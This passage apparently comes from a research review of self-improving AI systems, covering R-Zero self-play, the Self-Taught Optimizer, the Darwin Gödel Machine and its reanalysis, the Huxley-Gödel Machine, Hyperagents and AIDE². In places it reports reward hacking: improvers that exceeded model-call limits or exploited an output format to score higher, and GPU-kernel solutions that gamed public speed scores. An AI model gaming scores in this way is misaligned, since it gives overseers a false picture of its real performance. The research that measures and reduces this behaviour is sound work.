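*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the executor too. It trains two copies of a model separately. One copy, the Challenger, writes maths questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them. The Solver's most common answer is used as the label, as in TTRL, so a mistake repeated across its answers can make the label wrong.

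One round works as follows:

1. The Challenger writes questions, and the current Solver answers each one 10 times. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the question earns 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|. A five-way match earns 1, and a nine-way match earns 0.2.
2. The reward falls if the question resembles others in the same batch. If a quarter of the batch are near-copies, each loses 0.25.
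3. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The loop keeps those where between three and seven of the 10 answers match.
4. The Solver trains on these questions, with rewards for matching the labels.

The Challenger's reward measures how much the Solver's answers disagree, and they can disagree for reasons other than difficulty. A question with a missing condition, for example, can split the answers evenly and earn the maximum reward. Step 3 removes the questions with the least agreement, which probably include many of the faulty ones. Without this step, the average score on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

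Huang, Yu and colleagues checked the labels for 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. The table shows the results alongside the Solver's average score on outside maths benchmarks, for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters.

| Round | Maths benchmarks | Labels that matched GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% |
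| 2 | 48.4 | 69% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% |
| 4 | 46.5 | Not measured |

More than four fifths of the gain over three rounds came in the first, when the labels were most accurate. A fixed version of the Solver, graded against GPT-4o's answers, scored 59% on the first round's questions and 47% on the third's, so the questions were getting harder as the votes became less reliable. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, perhaps more on harder questions, so the true decline in label accuracy may be somewhat smaller than 16 points.

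Worse labels are a plausible cause of the fall in round 4, though the experiment does not isolate their effect. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights peaked earlier, after one and two rounds respectively. All three models stayed well above their starting scores. The agreement measured within the loop would not have revealed the decline, because the Challenger is trained to keep it near 50%.

R-Zero's temporary gains came partly from training the Challenger to choose good questions. With questions from an untrained Challenger, the 4-billion-weight model's score rose only to 44.4, according to the *R-Zero* project page. In Huang, Yu and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero also beat Absolute Zero on maths with all four base models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. So for a few rounds, training on maths questions with imperfect labels improved maths at least as much as training on code with perfect labels.

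### Tying questions and labels to outside facts

The simplest remedy is to add correct answers. When Huang, Yu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-weight model on human-labelled maths problems after each round of R-Zero, its best average was 51.3. Training on the labelled problems alone gave 49.0, about the same as R-Zero alone. The combined score had fallen to 49.6 by the third round, so the labels did not stop the decline at this size. A model with 8 billion weights was still improving at that point.

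*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) introduces R-Few, which adds human examples to the loop. The Challenger gets a few of them each time it writes questions, and the Solver trains on medium-difficulty questions from both the human and generated sets. This should keep the generated questions from becoming odd or ill-posed. It helps less with the accuracy of the labels, because the loop is otherwise the same as R-Zero's and the generated questions have no human answers.

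SPICE, another method from 2025, grounds the labels as well by retrieving passages from a large document collection and building each question and its answer from a passage. A common wrong answer gets no reward if the passage contradicts it. SPICE can cover subjects that a code executor can't check, but its answer key is only as accurate as the documents and the model's reading of them.

In *Agent0* (2026), two agents from the same base model compete while using tools. Tool use can correct a mistake that most attempts share, as tool checks on majority votes can, but only where a suitable tool exists.

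Researchers have also extended self-play without outside data. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies it to models that take in images. One model with 8 billion weights rose from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual maths in three rounds. Average accuracy was still rising after five rounds, whereas R-Zero's text models had begun to decline by then. *G-Zero* (2026) applies it to open-ended writing, which Huang, Yu and colleagues had considered out of reach for R-Zero because such tasks have no clear standard of correctness. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the Challenger and Solver, but, as with self-rewarding models, something has to establish that the judge is right.

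## Agents that rewrite their own code and keep what scores higher

Self-rewarding and self-play change a model's weights. A coding agent can instead edit its own scaffold, as it would edit any other program, and a benchmark can measure whether the new version solves more tasks.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, built around OpenAI's GPT-4. Its main component is a short program called an improver, which takes a piece of code and a utility function that scores the code. The improver prompts the language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is also code, it can take itself as input.

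That requires a way to score improvers, which the researchers call the meta-utility:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

Here, I is the improver, L is the language model, and D is a set of tasks, each with a starting solution s and a utility function u. The improver tries to improve each starting solution, and the meta-utility û is the average score of the results. An improver whose results score 0.6 on one task and 0.8 on another has a meta-utility of 0.7.

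The loop is short:

1. Start with a human-written improver, I₀.
2. Run the current improver on its own code, with û as the score to raise: I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).
3. Use whatever it returns as the next improver, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

The current version's code picks the winning candidate, with no separate acceptance rule, so a rewrite can also change how the system chooses among later candidates. After ten rounds, one improver kept a list of the three best solutions so far and switched between refining them and trying new ideas.

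The main test was learning parity with noise. A program is given strings of ten bits, each labelled odd or even according to the number of 1s in certain positions. It must predict the labels of new strings without being told which positions count, and some of the labels it learns from are wrong. With GPT-4, the human-written improver produced programs that were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One to three rounds of self-improvement raised the average accuracy on 50 new instances of the problem. GPT-4 was not shown the parity problem while it was rewriting the improver, so it could not have written a parity solver into the code.

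Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers and tried it on five other problems without further changes.

| Problem | Starting solution | After the original improver | After the self-improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment (modified) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maximum cut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
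| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The self-improved version did better on all five problems, though only barely on quadratic assignment. None of these problems had influenced its development, so this is good evidence that it was a more capable improver. The evidence is limited to one improver and to small puzzles that a computer can score in seconds.

Weaker models made the improver worse. With GPT-3.5, average performance fell over the rounds, and only 3 of 25 runs produced a gain of at least 3%. When most proposals did harm, the best of them could be a program that returned its input unchanged, and progress then stopped. Performance also fell with the open model Mixtral, but more slowly, because most of its edits were small and harmless.

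Even with GPT-4, the scoring had to be designed carefully. An early version of the parity score gave accuracies above 1,000% because one rewrite returned its predictions in an unexpected format. When the researchers did not strictly enforce limits on the number of model calls, programs that exceeded them scored better, so the improver selected those programs.

### Why a better improver of tasks may be worse at improving itself

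STOP's meta-utility measures how well an improver handles ordinary tasks, on the assumption that the skill carries over to the improver's own code. That assumption can fail with a strategy GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed, which randomly replaced text in each line of a program with a low probability. If the probability were 1% per line, a 20-line solution to a task would be unchanged 82% of the time, but a 200-line improver only 13% of the time. Such a strategy can score acceptably on the tasks and then break the improver in the next round.

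Zelikman and colleagues also give a non-circular definition of skill at improving improvers. Each step depends on the toss of a weighted coin that lands heads with probability λ. On heads, the current improver works on an ordinary task, and its result there is the final score. On tails, the improver rewrites itself, and the process repeats with the rewritten version. With λ = 0.25, the process uses an improver four times on average, counting the final task. To score well, an improver must produce successors that are still useful several generations later. STOP's experiments used the simpler û.

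### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues chose coding tasks for the Darwin Gödel Machine because they assume that an agent with a higher coding score is better at modifying itself. These tasks are closer to self-modification than finding parity bits is. The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects that human reviewers confirmed were solvable. A second benchmark, Polyglot, has programming exercises in several languages.

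The first agent was deliberately simple. It had one tool for running commands and another for editing files, which could only view or replace a whole file. One iteration goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. It picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. On SWE-bench, it sometimes uses a general goal from the designers instead, such as not submitting empty answers.
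3. OpenAI's o1 model reads the agent's code, the log of the failed attempt, and the benchmark's private tests and their results. It proposes one improvement, written as a feature request. Its instructions say that the improvement must not be specific to the failed task.
4. The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes the change to its own code.
5. The new version attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200.
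6. The archive keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The score therefore has its effect mainly in step 1. If an agent has score α and n working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children has a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 30% and has none has 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. Every agent below 100% keeps some chance of selection. This mattered in the SWE-bench run, where two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents.

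Showing the private tests to o1 could leak answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits and found no sign of this. Overfitting to particular software projects would be harder to detect by inspection, and the first 60 SWE-bench tasks come from only two projects, Django and Sphinx.

### Results and ablations

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), the best systems scored about 50% in late 2024 and passed 70% by late 2025. On Polyglot, the score rose 24 points on the selection tasks (from 14.0% to 38.0%) but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark (from 14.2% to 30.7%). Choosing the highest of many noisy scores would produce a gap like this, and so would fitting to the selection tasks. The full benchmark includes the selection tasks, so the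 gain on the other tasks was probably smaller still.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each one contributed.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edit the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edit the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

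Without an archive, the system made almost no progress. The score gap between the self-editing system and the version with a fixed editor is the main evidence that self-improvement builds on itself. On SWE-bench, that evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares single runs. The full run also cost about $22,000, against about $10,000 for each of the first two reduced versions. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap there is less likely to be luck.

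Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe a system that always builds on the best version so far. "Best" here takes cost and speed into account:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

The formula caps cost at $10 and time at 300 seconds, and running out of time halves the result. Saving $2 per task counts as much as raising the score by 10 percentage points. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The rise was uneven. The score was 38% in round 4, and it jumped from 27% in round 13 to 53% in round 14. Swings that large on 50 tasks make the exact size of the gain doubtful, though six of the last seven versions scored at least 44%. The agent improved little in a separate run on mathematics and science questions. The underlying reasoning model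 was already strong, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added scaffolding interrupted its reasoning.

### Do the gains carry over?

Zhang and colleagues tested their best agents with other language models and on the benchmark that had played no part in choosing them.

| Benchmark used in the run | What changed in the test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
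| SWE-bench | Model: o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Benchmark: Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Benchmark: SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The third row is the most persuasive because lucky scores on SWE-bench could not have produced its result. An agent that had developed on SWE-bench doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot and came within two points of the agent that had developed on Polyglot. The gains probably carried over because the same basic repairs, such as editing a few lines instead of overwriting a file, help on both benchmarks.

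The last two rows are much weaker. The Polyglot run used o3-mini to solve the tasks, and its best agent raised the score of each of the two Claude models by just over one point. The run seems to have mostly fixed problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not, though Zhang and colleagues count the result as general improvement.

### Did the edits fix the failures that prompted them?

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tests a natural explanation of these results, which is that the system works like a programmer who studies a failure, finds the cause and fixes it. The paper uses the logs that Zhang and colleagues had made public.

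The test works because the system picks the failed task at random. Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its edited child solves 4 of them. If the log of the chosen failure had no influence on which tasks the edit repaired, the chosen task had a 4 in 40, or 10%, chance of being repaired. If edits address the failures in the logs, the chosen tasks should be repaired more often than that. Adding up these chances over many edits gives the number of chosen tasks we would expect to be repaired if the logs did not matter.

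Across six runs, 145 edits met three conditions: a real task had prompted the edit, the new version worked, and the system had tested it on that task. These edits repaired 12 of the failures that had prompted them (8.3%), compared with an expected 16.4. They repaired 11.6% of their parents' other failures. The difference of −3.3 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −8.2 to +2.0, so the logs probably did no harm, but they gave no detectable help. In the main SWE-bench run, none of 23 edits repaired the failure that had prompted it.

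He also ran the test as a series of bets, like the one for confirming a candidate. Betting on targeted repair would have turned $1 into about 15 cents, while evidence at the 5% level requires reaching $20. The sample was large enough to detect a big effect. If seeing the log had raised the chance of repair by 10 percentage points, roughly doubling it, a standard version of the test would have detected the effect 96% of the time. It would have detected a 6-point increase 72% of the time.

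Although o1's instructions ask for a general improvement, he argues that a general edit chosen because of one failure should still fix that failure more often than a random other one, provided that it removes the cause. The exception is a cause that all the failures share. The edit then helps them all equally, and the test shows no difference even though the diagnosis was right. This may explain part of the result. Early in the main run, three different failures from two software projects led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines.

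### Selection without direction

In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average change in score was +1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Across the three SWE-bench runs, edits based on the designers' goals did no better than edits based on o1's diagnoses of failures, with average changes of +0.34 and +0.33 points respectively.

He then tested whether selection could turn such edits into the rise that Zhang and colleagues reported. He simulated each SWE-bench run 2,000 times with edits whose true effects averaged zero. He took the share of working versions, the spread of effects and the amount of noise from the logs, and used the system's own rules for choosing parents.

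| Run | Highest score observed | Median simulated | Range of the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Fixed editor | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

In the simulation, each edit either helps or harms the agent, and the average effect is zero only because the two balance out. Selection favours the helpful edits, so the simulated gains are not just lucky measurements. The simulation is therefore compatible with a final agent that is much better than the first, including on Polyglot.

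The simulation is weaker evidence about how the real run worked. It takes its inputs from the runs it tries to reproduce, so it shows only that undirected edits would have been enough. The close match for the run without an archive was nearly guaranteed, because He assumed that edits in that run had no real effect. If the wide ranges are about right, the ablation's results, one run at 50% and one at 39%, could also easily have been reversed.

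He did find one clear advantage to self-editing, which is that more of the edits produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, 49% of self-edits did so, rising from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the first agent served as a fixed editor, the share was 33%, falling from 42% to 23%. On Polyglot, the shares were 75% for self-edits and 23% for the fixed editor. The fixed editor had more trouble as the code it was editing moved further from its own, while self-editing agents did not have this problem.

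The reanalysis therefore supports part of the assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine. Self-editing produced more working versions to select from, although a system that starts with 43% working versions can increase that share at most about 2.3 times. But agents with higher scores did not make edits that raised the score more, and the average change in score declined over the generations.

He's results count against the idea that the system diagnosed and repaired particular failures, and that better agents wrote better edits. They do not refute the 30-point gain, the transfer to Polyglot or the value of the archive. The logs come from one system using language models that are now well out of date, and the researchers tested each version only once.

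### When seeing a failure does help

After the reanalysis, He ran controlled experiments on small models. In the first, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, answered 180 reasoning questions while following a short set of instructions. It then received one of its failures with the correct answer and rewrote the instructions. Some runs began with sound instructions, and others with instructions to which He had added bad rules, such as rounding every arithmetic result to the nearest ten.

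| | Sound instructions | Instructions with bad rules |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 79.4% | 53.3% |
| Repaired the failure shown | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| Repaired other failures | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Average change in score | −19.0 points | +5.4 points |
| Rewrites that beat the original | 4 of 27 | 21 of 28 |

Here the edits were clearly aimed at the failure shown, so the test can detect targeted repair. But fixing the target did not make the agent better. Rewrites of instructions that were already sound repaired about 10 failures on average and broke about 44 correct answers. Many rewrites dropped or changed a line about keeping answers short and in a fixed format, and more than half of the newly wrong answers were too long or in the wrong form. Marking more leniently and allowing longer answers cut the loss to 9.8 points, which is still large.

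The model was also poor at recognising a bad rule. One added rule told it to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the marking required "5". In 6 of 12 such cases, it diagnosed the error as a failure to follow the rule. None of the 12 rewrites fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

He wrote down the hypotheses and analysis for the second study in advance, prevented the editor from changing the formatting line, and scored every rewrite on held-out questions. Qwen3-4B repaired a given failure 20 points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing another from the same category. For a second model, Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and could have been due to chance. With the formatting line protected, rewrites of sound instructions changed Qwen's held-out score by no more than a point on average. This suggests that changes to the line caused much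 of the earlier damage, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

In another part of the study, an agent answered questions about a shop's records by writing short programs that used a library of helper functions, which it could edit. Seeing a different failure of the same type helped as much as seeing the target failure, because the two usually had the same cause. In such a situation, the test on the public logs would find nothing. In tests by He, held-out accuracy rose by 11.2 points when the editor was told which part of the agent to change, compared with 4.4 points when it could rewrite everything.

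He also ran loops of eight edits with Qwen, keeping each version whose score on a separate development set did not fall. Loops that started from instructions with a bad rule gained 13 to 15 points on held-out questions by removing it, while loops that started from sound instructions gained less than one point. Self-editing helped most when many failures had one cause that the editor could change. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent may have been in that position, because its editing tool was crude.

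Several failures might guide the editor better than one. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sometimes show the editor two attempts by the same agent on different tasks, or attempts by two agents on the same task. They argue mathematically that two failures with a common cause leave fewer possible causes to consider. The proof assumes that the editor makes these comparisons correctly, and He's results cast doubt on that assumption for single failures. Their system raised a Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%.

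### A rerun with newer models

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with two newer language models. They used 60 problems from SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, for selection and kept subsets of SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot as hidden tests. The table shows scores before and after. The DeepSeek figures are averages of three runs, and the Qwen figures come from one.

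| Language model | Selection tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.0% → 86.7% | 64.0% → 63.3% | 64.0% → 62.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 33.3% → 50.0% | 48.0% → 54.0% | 50.0% → 50.0% |

With DeepSeek, the agent gained nearly 27 points on the selection tasks but nothing on the hidden tests. An acceptance rule that used only the selection tasks would have counted this as a large improvement. The original gains, by contrast, transferred to Polyglot. The more likely explanation for the difference is that the changes fitted the 60 selection tasks. The agent's much higher starting level may also have left fewer basic faults to fix, but there was still room for general improvement. Another method that the same researchers tried, which never scores candidates on tasks, raised the same starting agent to 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot.

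The rerun also limits how far He's figures apply to current models. In one run of the other method, the DeepSeek model made seven separate edits to the starting agent after reading its code, without seeing a log of a failed task. When the researchers later scored the seven resulting versions on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, six solved between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh solved 3.3%. Including the seventh, they averaged between 66% and 72%, compared with 60% for the starting agent. So at least for first edits to a simple agent, a newer model's changes can help on average before any selection.

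## Testing whether a new version is better at making improvements

In He's reanalysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents with higher coding scores did not write better edits. This is plausible because improving an agent requires only some of the same skills as solving tasks. An editor has to work out why the agent fails and change its code without breaking what already works. These skills overlap a lot with those needed for coding tasks, but very little with those needed for tasks such as writing poems. How easy an agent is to improve also depends on its own code. An agent can gain points from many special cases that make every later edit harder, or lose a few points while gaining a tool that makes later edits easier.

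The direct way to measure a version's ability to make improvements is to let it produce further versions and score those. Each measurement then requires at least one round of self-improvement, and luck affects both the editing and the testing.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

A search that keeps an archive has already produced many descendants, and Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, use them as evidence. They call an agent together with all its descendants a clade, a term from biology. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected ability of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends:

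CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], taken over every agent a′ in the final clade of a

U is the share of tasks that an agent can truly solve, and the expectation E is taken over the ways the search might continue. An edit that only improves an agent's logs can have a high CMP without raising the agent's own score.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with exact CMP values could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of a fixed budget, and that each edit uses one unit of it. Nobody has the exact values, so the theorem gives a reason to aim at CMP but doesn't guarantee the same result for any particular estimate of it.

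Their estimate is the share of tests passed by the whole clade, adding up the results of the agent and all its descendants. This is an average, although the definition asks for a maximum. The system partly makes up for that by testing promising agents more often, which gives them more weight. It works as follows:

1. If N tests have taken place so far and N^0.6 is at least the number of agents, the system creates a new agent. Otherwise it runs one more test. After 800 tests it has about 55 agents, with fewer than 15 tests each on average.
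2. To choose an agent to edit, it draws a random number for each one from the distribution Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F)), where S and F are the clade's passes and failures. The agent with the highest draw edits itself.
3. To choose an agent to test, it does the same with each agent's own passes and failures.
4. At the end, it returns the agent with the best pessimistic estimate, so a high score from a handful of tests is not enough.

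The Beta distribution covers the plausible values of a success rate and narrows as results come in. A clade with few tests produces widely varying draws, so it sometimes wins, which allows its success rate to be estimated better. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and grows, which concentrates the choices on the strongest clades towards the end. Statisticians call this method Thompson sampling.

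Suppose agents A and B have each edited themselves twice, and every agent has attempted 20 tasks.

| Agent | Own result | Result of its clade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 of 20 (70%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Each of A's two children | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Each of B's two children | 13 of 20 (65%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

A rule that always edits the highest scorer picks A. But A's edits each lowered the score by 30 points, while B's each raised it by 15. If the next edits resemble the earlier ones, A's next child will score about 40% and B's about 65%, so B is the better parent. With τ = 1, B's draw is higher than A's about 86% of the time. B's children have even higher estimates, so the system would often edit one of them instead.

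A may be a strong agent that is bad at editing itself. Or its high score may have been luck, since a score from 20 tests can easily be off by 10 points. Its children's scores are further evidence of A's own ability because they share most of its code. The clade estimate doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also counts ability that the children inherited. An agent that scores 60% and whose children all score 60% gets an estimate of 60%, although it has improved nothing. CMP therefore measures how promising a line of agents is, which is useful for a search but is not quite the same as skill at making improvements.

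### How well the clade estimate predicts

Wang and colleagues ran three systems from the same starting agent: their own, the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Robeyns and colleagues' agent. After each run, they compared the number that had guided the search with the best score that each agent's descendants achieved. To avoid circularity, they left out the agent itself, and for their own estimate they also left out the branch that contained the best descendant. The table gives the correlations. The weighted figures count an agent more heavily if its prediction rests on more tests.

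| What guided the search | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (Robeyns and colleagues' agent) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade estimate | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The clade estimate is ahead in every column, though only slightly in the second. Each row comes from a different run, so the rows do not compare predictions about the same agents. Part of the advantage also probably comes from having more data. A score from a few tests is noisy, and that noise would weaken its correlation with later success even if true coding ability predicted that success perfectly.

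Each system had a budget of 800 tests. The starting agent solved 40.0% of a 60-task SWE-bench subset and 20.3% of Polyglot.

| System | SWE-bench subset | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robeyns and colleagues' agent | 50.0% | Got stuck after 360 tests | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

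On the SWE-bench subset, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which could be luck. Its savings in computing time, by factors of 2.4 and 6.9, are too large to be explained that way. But the two systems ran the same number of tests, so the savings probably come mostly from the Huxley-Gödel Machine's scheduling. It starts a new edit or test as soon as a processor is free, without waiting for a new agent to finish a whole batch.

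In a longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the run, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so the final agent was also better at coding on new tasks. To find out whether it was better at making improvements too, someone would have to give it and the first agent the same code to improve and compare the results.

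### Moving an improver to a new subject

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not edit the step that turned a failure into an instruction. A hyperagent is a single program made up of a task agent, which attempts the tasks, and a meta agent, which can rewrite the whole program, including its own code.

The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes one call to a language model. Its meta agent receives the program's code, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left, and has tools for running commands and editing files. The search picks parents from an archive much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change the tests or the rule for choosing parents.

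Although nobody had tailored the system to coding, it gained about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots, including on held-out tasks. In both areas it beat the Darwin Gödel Machine, which did poorly outside coding unless people customised it.

Those scores still measure task performance. To measure improvement ability separately, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics and had them produce new task agents for grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. They then measured how well those agents graded. A hyperagent that had only become good at reviewing papers should have little advantage in this test. The transferred hyperagents produced better maths graders, and when the researchers separated the task agent from the meta agent, nearly all of the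 benefit came from the meta agent. Gains from one subject also added to the gains from further self-improvement in another.

This is good evidence that the hyperagents became better improvers. Among other things, their meta agents had acquired a lasting memory and a record of how each version performed, both of which help in any subject. But a human engineer would probably have added both at the start, so the result shows progress from a very low starting point. Zhang and colleagues say that their experiments, which used unchanging language models and fixed tests, do not establish that improvement can speed itself up.

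### AIDE² and the human-built agent

An improver that people have spent years on is harder to beat. Weco AI tried this with AIDE², the loop that rewrites a stripped-down research agent. The baseline was the company's production agent, which took two years of human work and also did the rewriting during the main run.

About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public scores, which the agent could see, so the loop would have accepted different rewrites if it had selected on those instead of the private scores. Every version gets the same dollar budget, which covers its calls to the language model and the cost of running its code. Without that limit, a version could raise its grade just by spending more.

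The selection tasks came from three families: training machine-learning models, writing heuristics for hard combinatorial problems, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. In the eight-day run, the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-built agent's 0.749. The seven accepted rewrites gained 0.011 each on average. Srikanth and colleagues treat losses of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise, so one or two of the seven may have been accepted by luck. Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites.

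The original agent always built on its best solution and put its whole history into every prompt. The version from step 85 divides its effort among five styles of solution and, every five steps, reworks its best solution in a different style. It reads a short summary instead of the full history, so by the end of a run its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than the original's, depending on the benchmark, which leaves money for more attempts. The new version also contains a rule meant to avoid choosing solutions that scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed this rule on the held-out runs, it had never changed a choice. An acceptance rule based only on the total grade can accept code like this that has no effect, along with the useful changes.

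The four held-out benchmarks cover programming contests (ALE-Bench), machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench), research codebases (FML-Bench) and a weather-forecasting model (WeatherBench 2). The table gives average scores with standard errors.

| Version | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
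| Step 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Step 85 | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The improvement over the original is clear, but the comparison with the human-built agent is more mixed. The step-85 version is far ahead on programming contests, where the human-built agent did no better than the original. The two are level on research codebases, and the gap on machine-learning competitions is about one standard error. Although it comes from a single task, the weather result is striking because none of the selection tasks resembled the weather task, and both evolved versions found nearly the same solution in all three runs.

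The better scaffold also helped language models other than Gemini 3 Flash, the model used during selection. With a larger budget on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 using the step-85 scaffold, while the stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 using the original one. On MLE-Bench, however, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5.

Weco designed the loop, supplied the human-built agent and ran these comparisons, so it was testing one of its own products against another. The human-built agent seems to be a fair standard on FML-Bench, where it scored slightly above six agents that the benchmark's creators had evaluated. Independent researchers have more reason than Weco to look for a benchmark on which the evolved agent does worse.

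### Why reward hacking may have fallen

In the GPU-kernel test, where reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, Srikanth and colleagues counted a kernel as a hack if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast as the reference when tested alone, but crashed or lost over half of that speed-up in training. Out of 38 cases, the original agent produced 21 hacks, the step-85 version 12 and the human-built agent 15. The fall from 21 to 12 is probably not just luck, but the difference of three between the step-85 version and the human-built agent could easily be.

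Kernels were not among the selection tasks, but the loop selected on private scores, and a solution that exploits the public score tends to do badly on those. One accepted change added a note to every prompt that asks for code, with the instruction to prefer robust solutions because private data will decide the score. This could well reduce hacking on kernels too, but the researchers did not establish which change was responsible. Hacking could also have fallen because more kernels gained no speed even by themselves, since the definition doesn't count those as hacks.

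### The ignition test

Self-improvement would compound only if the improved agents were better at making improvements than the agent that produced them. Srikanth and colleagues tested this in what they call the ignition test. They ran the loop six times for 50 steps each, with the step-47 version as the code to improve. The step-47 version did the rewriting in three runs and the human-built agent did it in the other three, with everything else the same.

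The average final grade was practically the same with the evolved agent from step 47 (0.780) as with the human-built agent (0.782). Runs with the evolved agent came close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, so the evolved agent may work faster. But the runs varied so much that the researchers consider this difference inconclusive too. They conclude only that the evolved agent was not obviously worse at making improvements.

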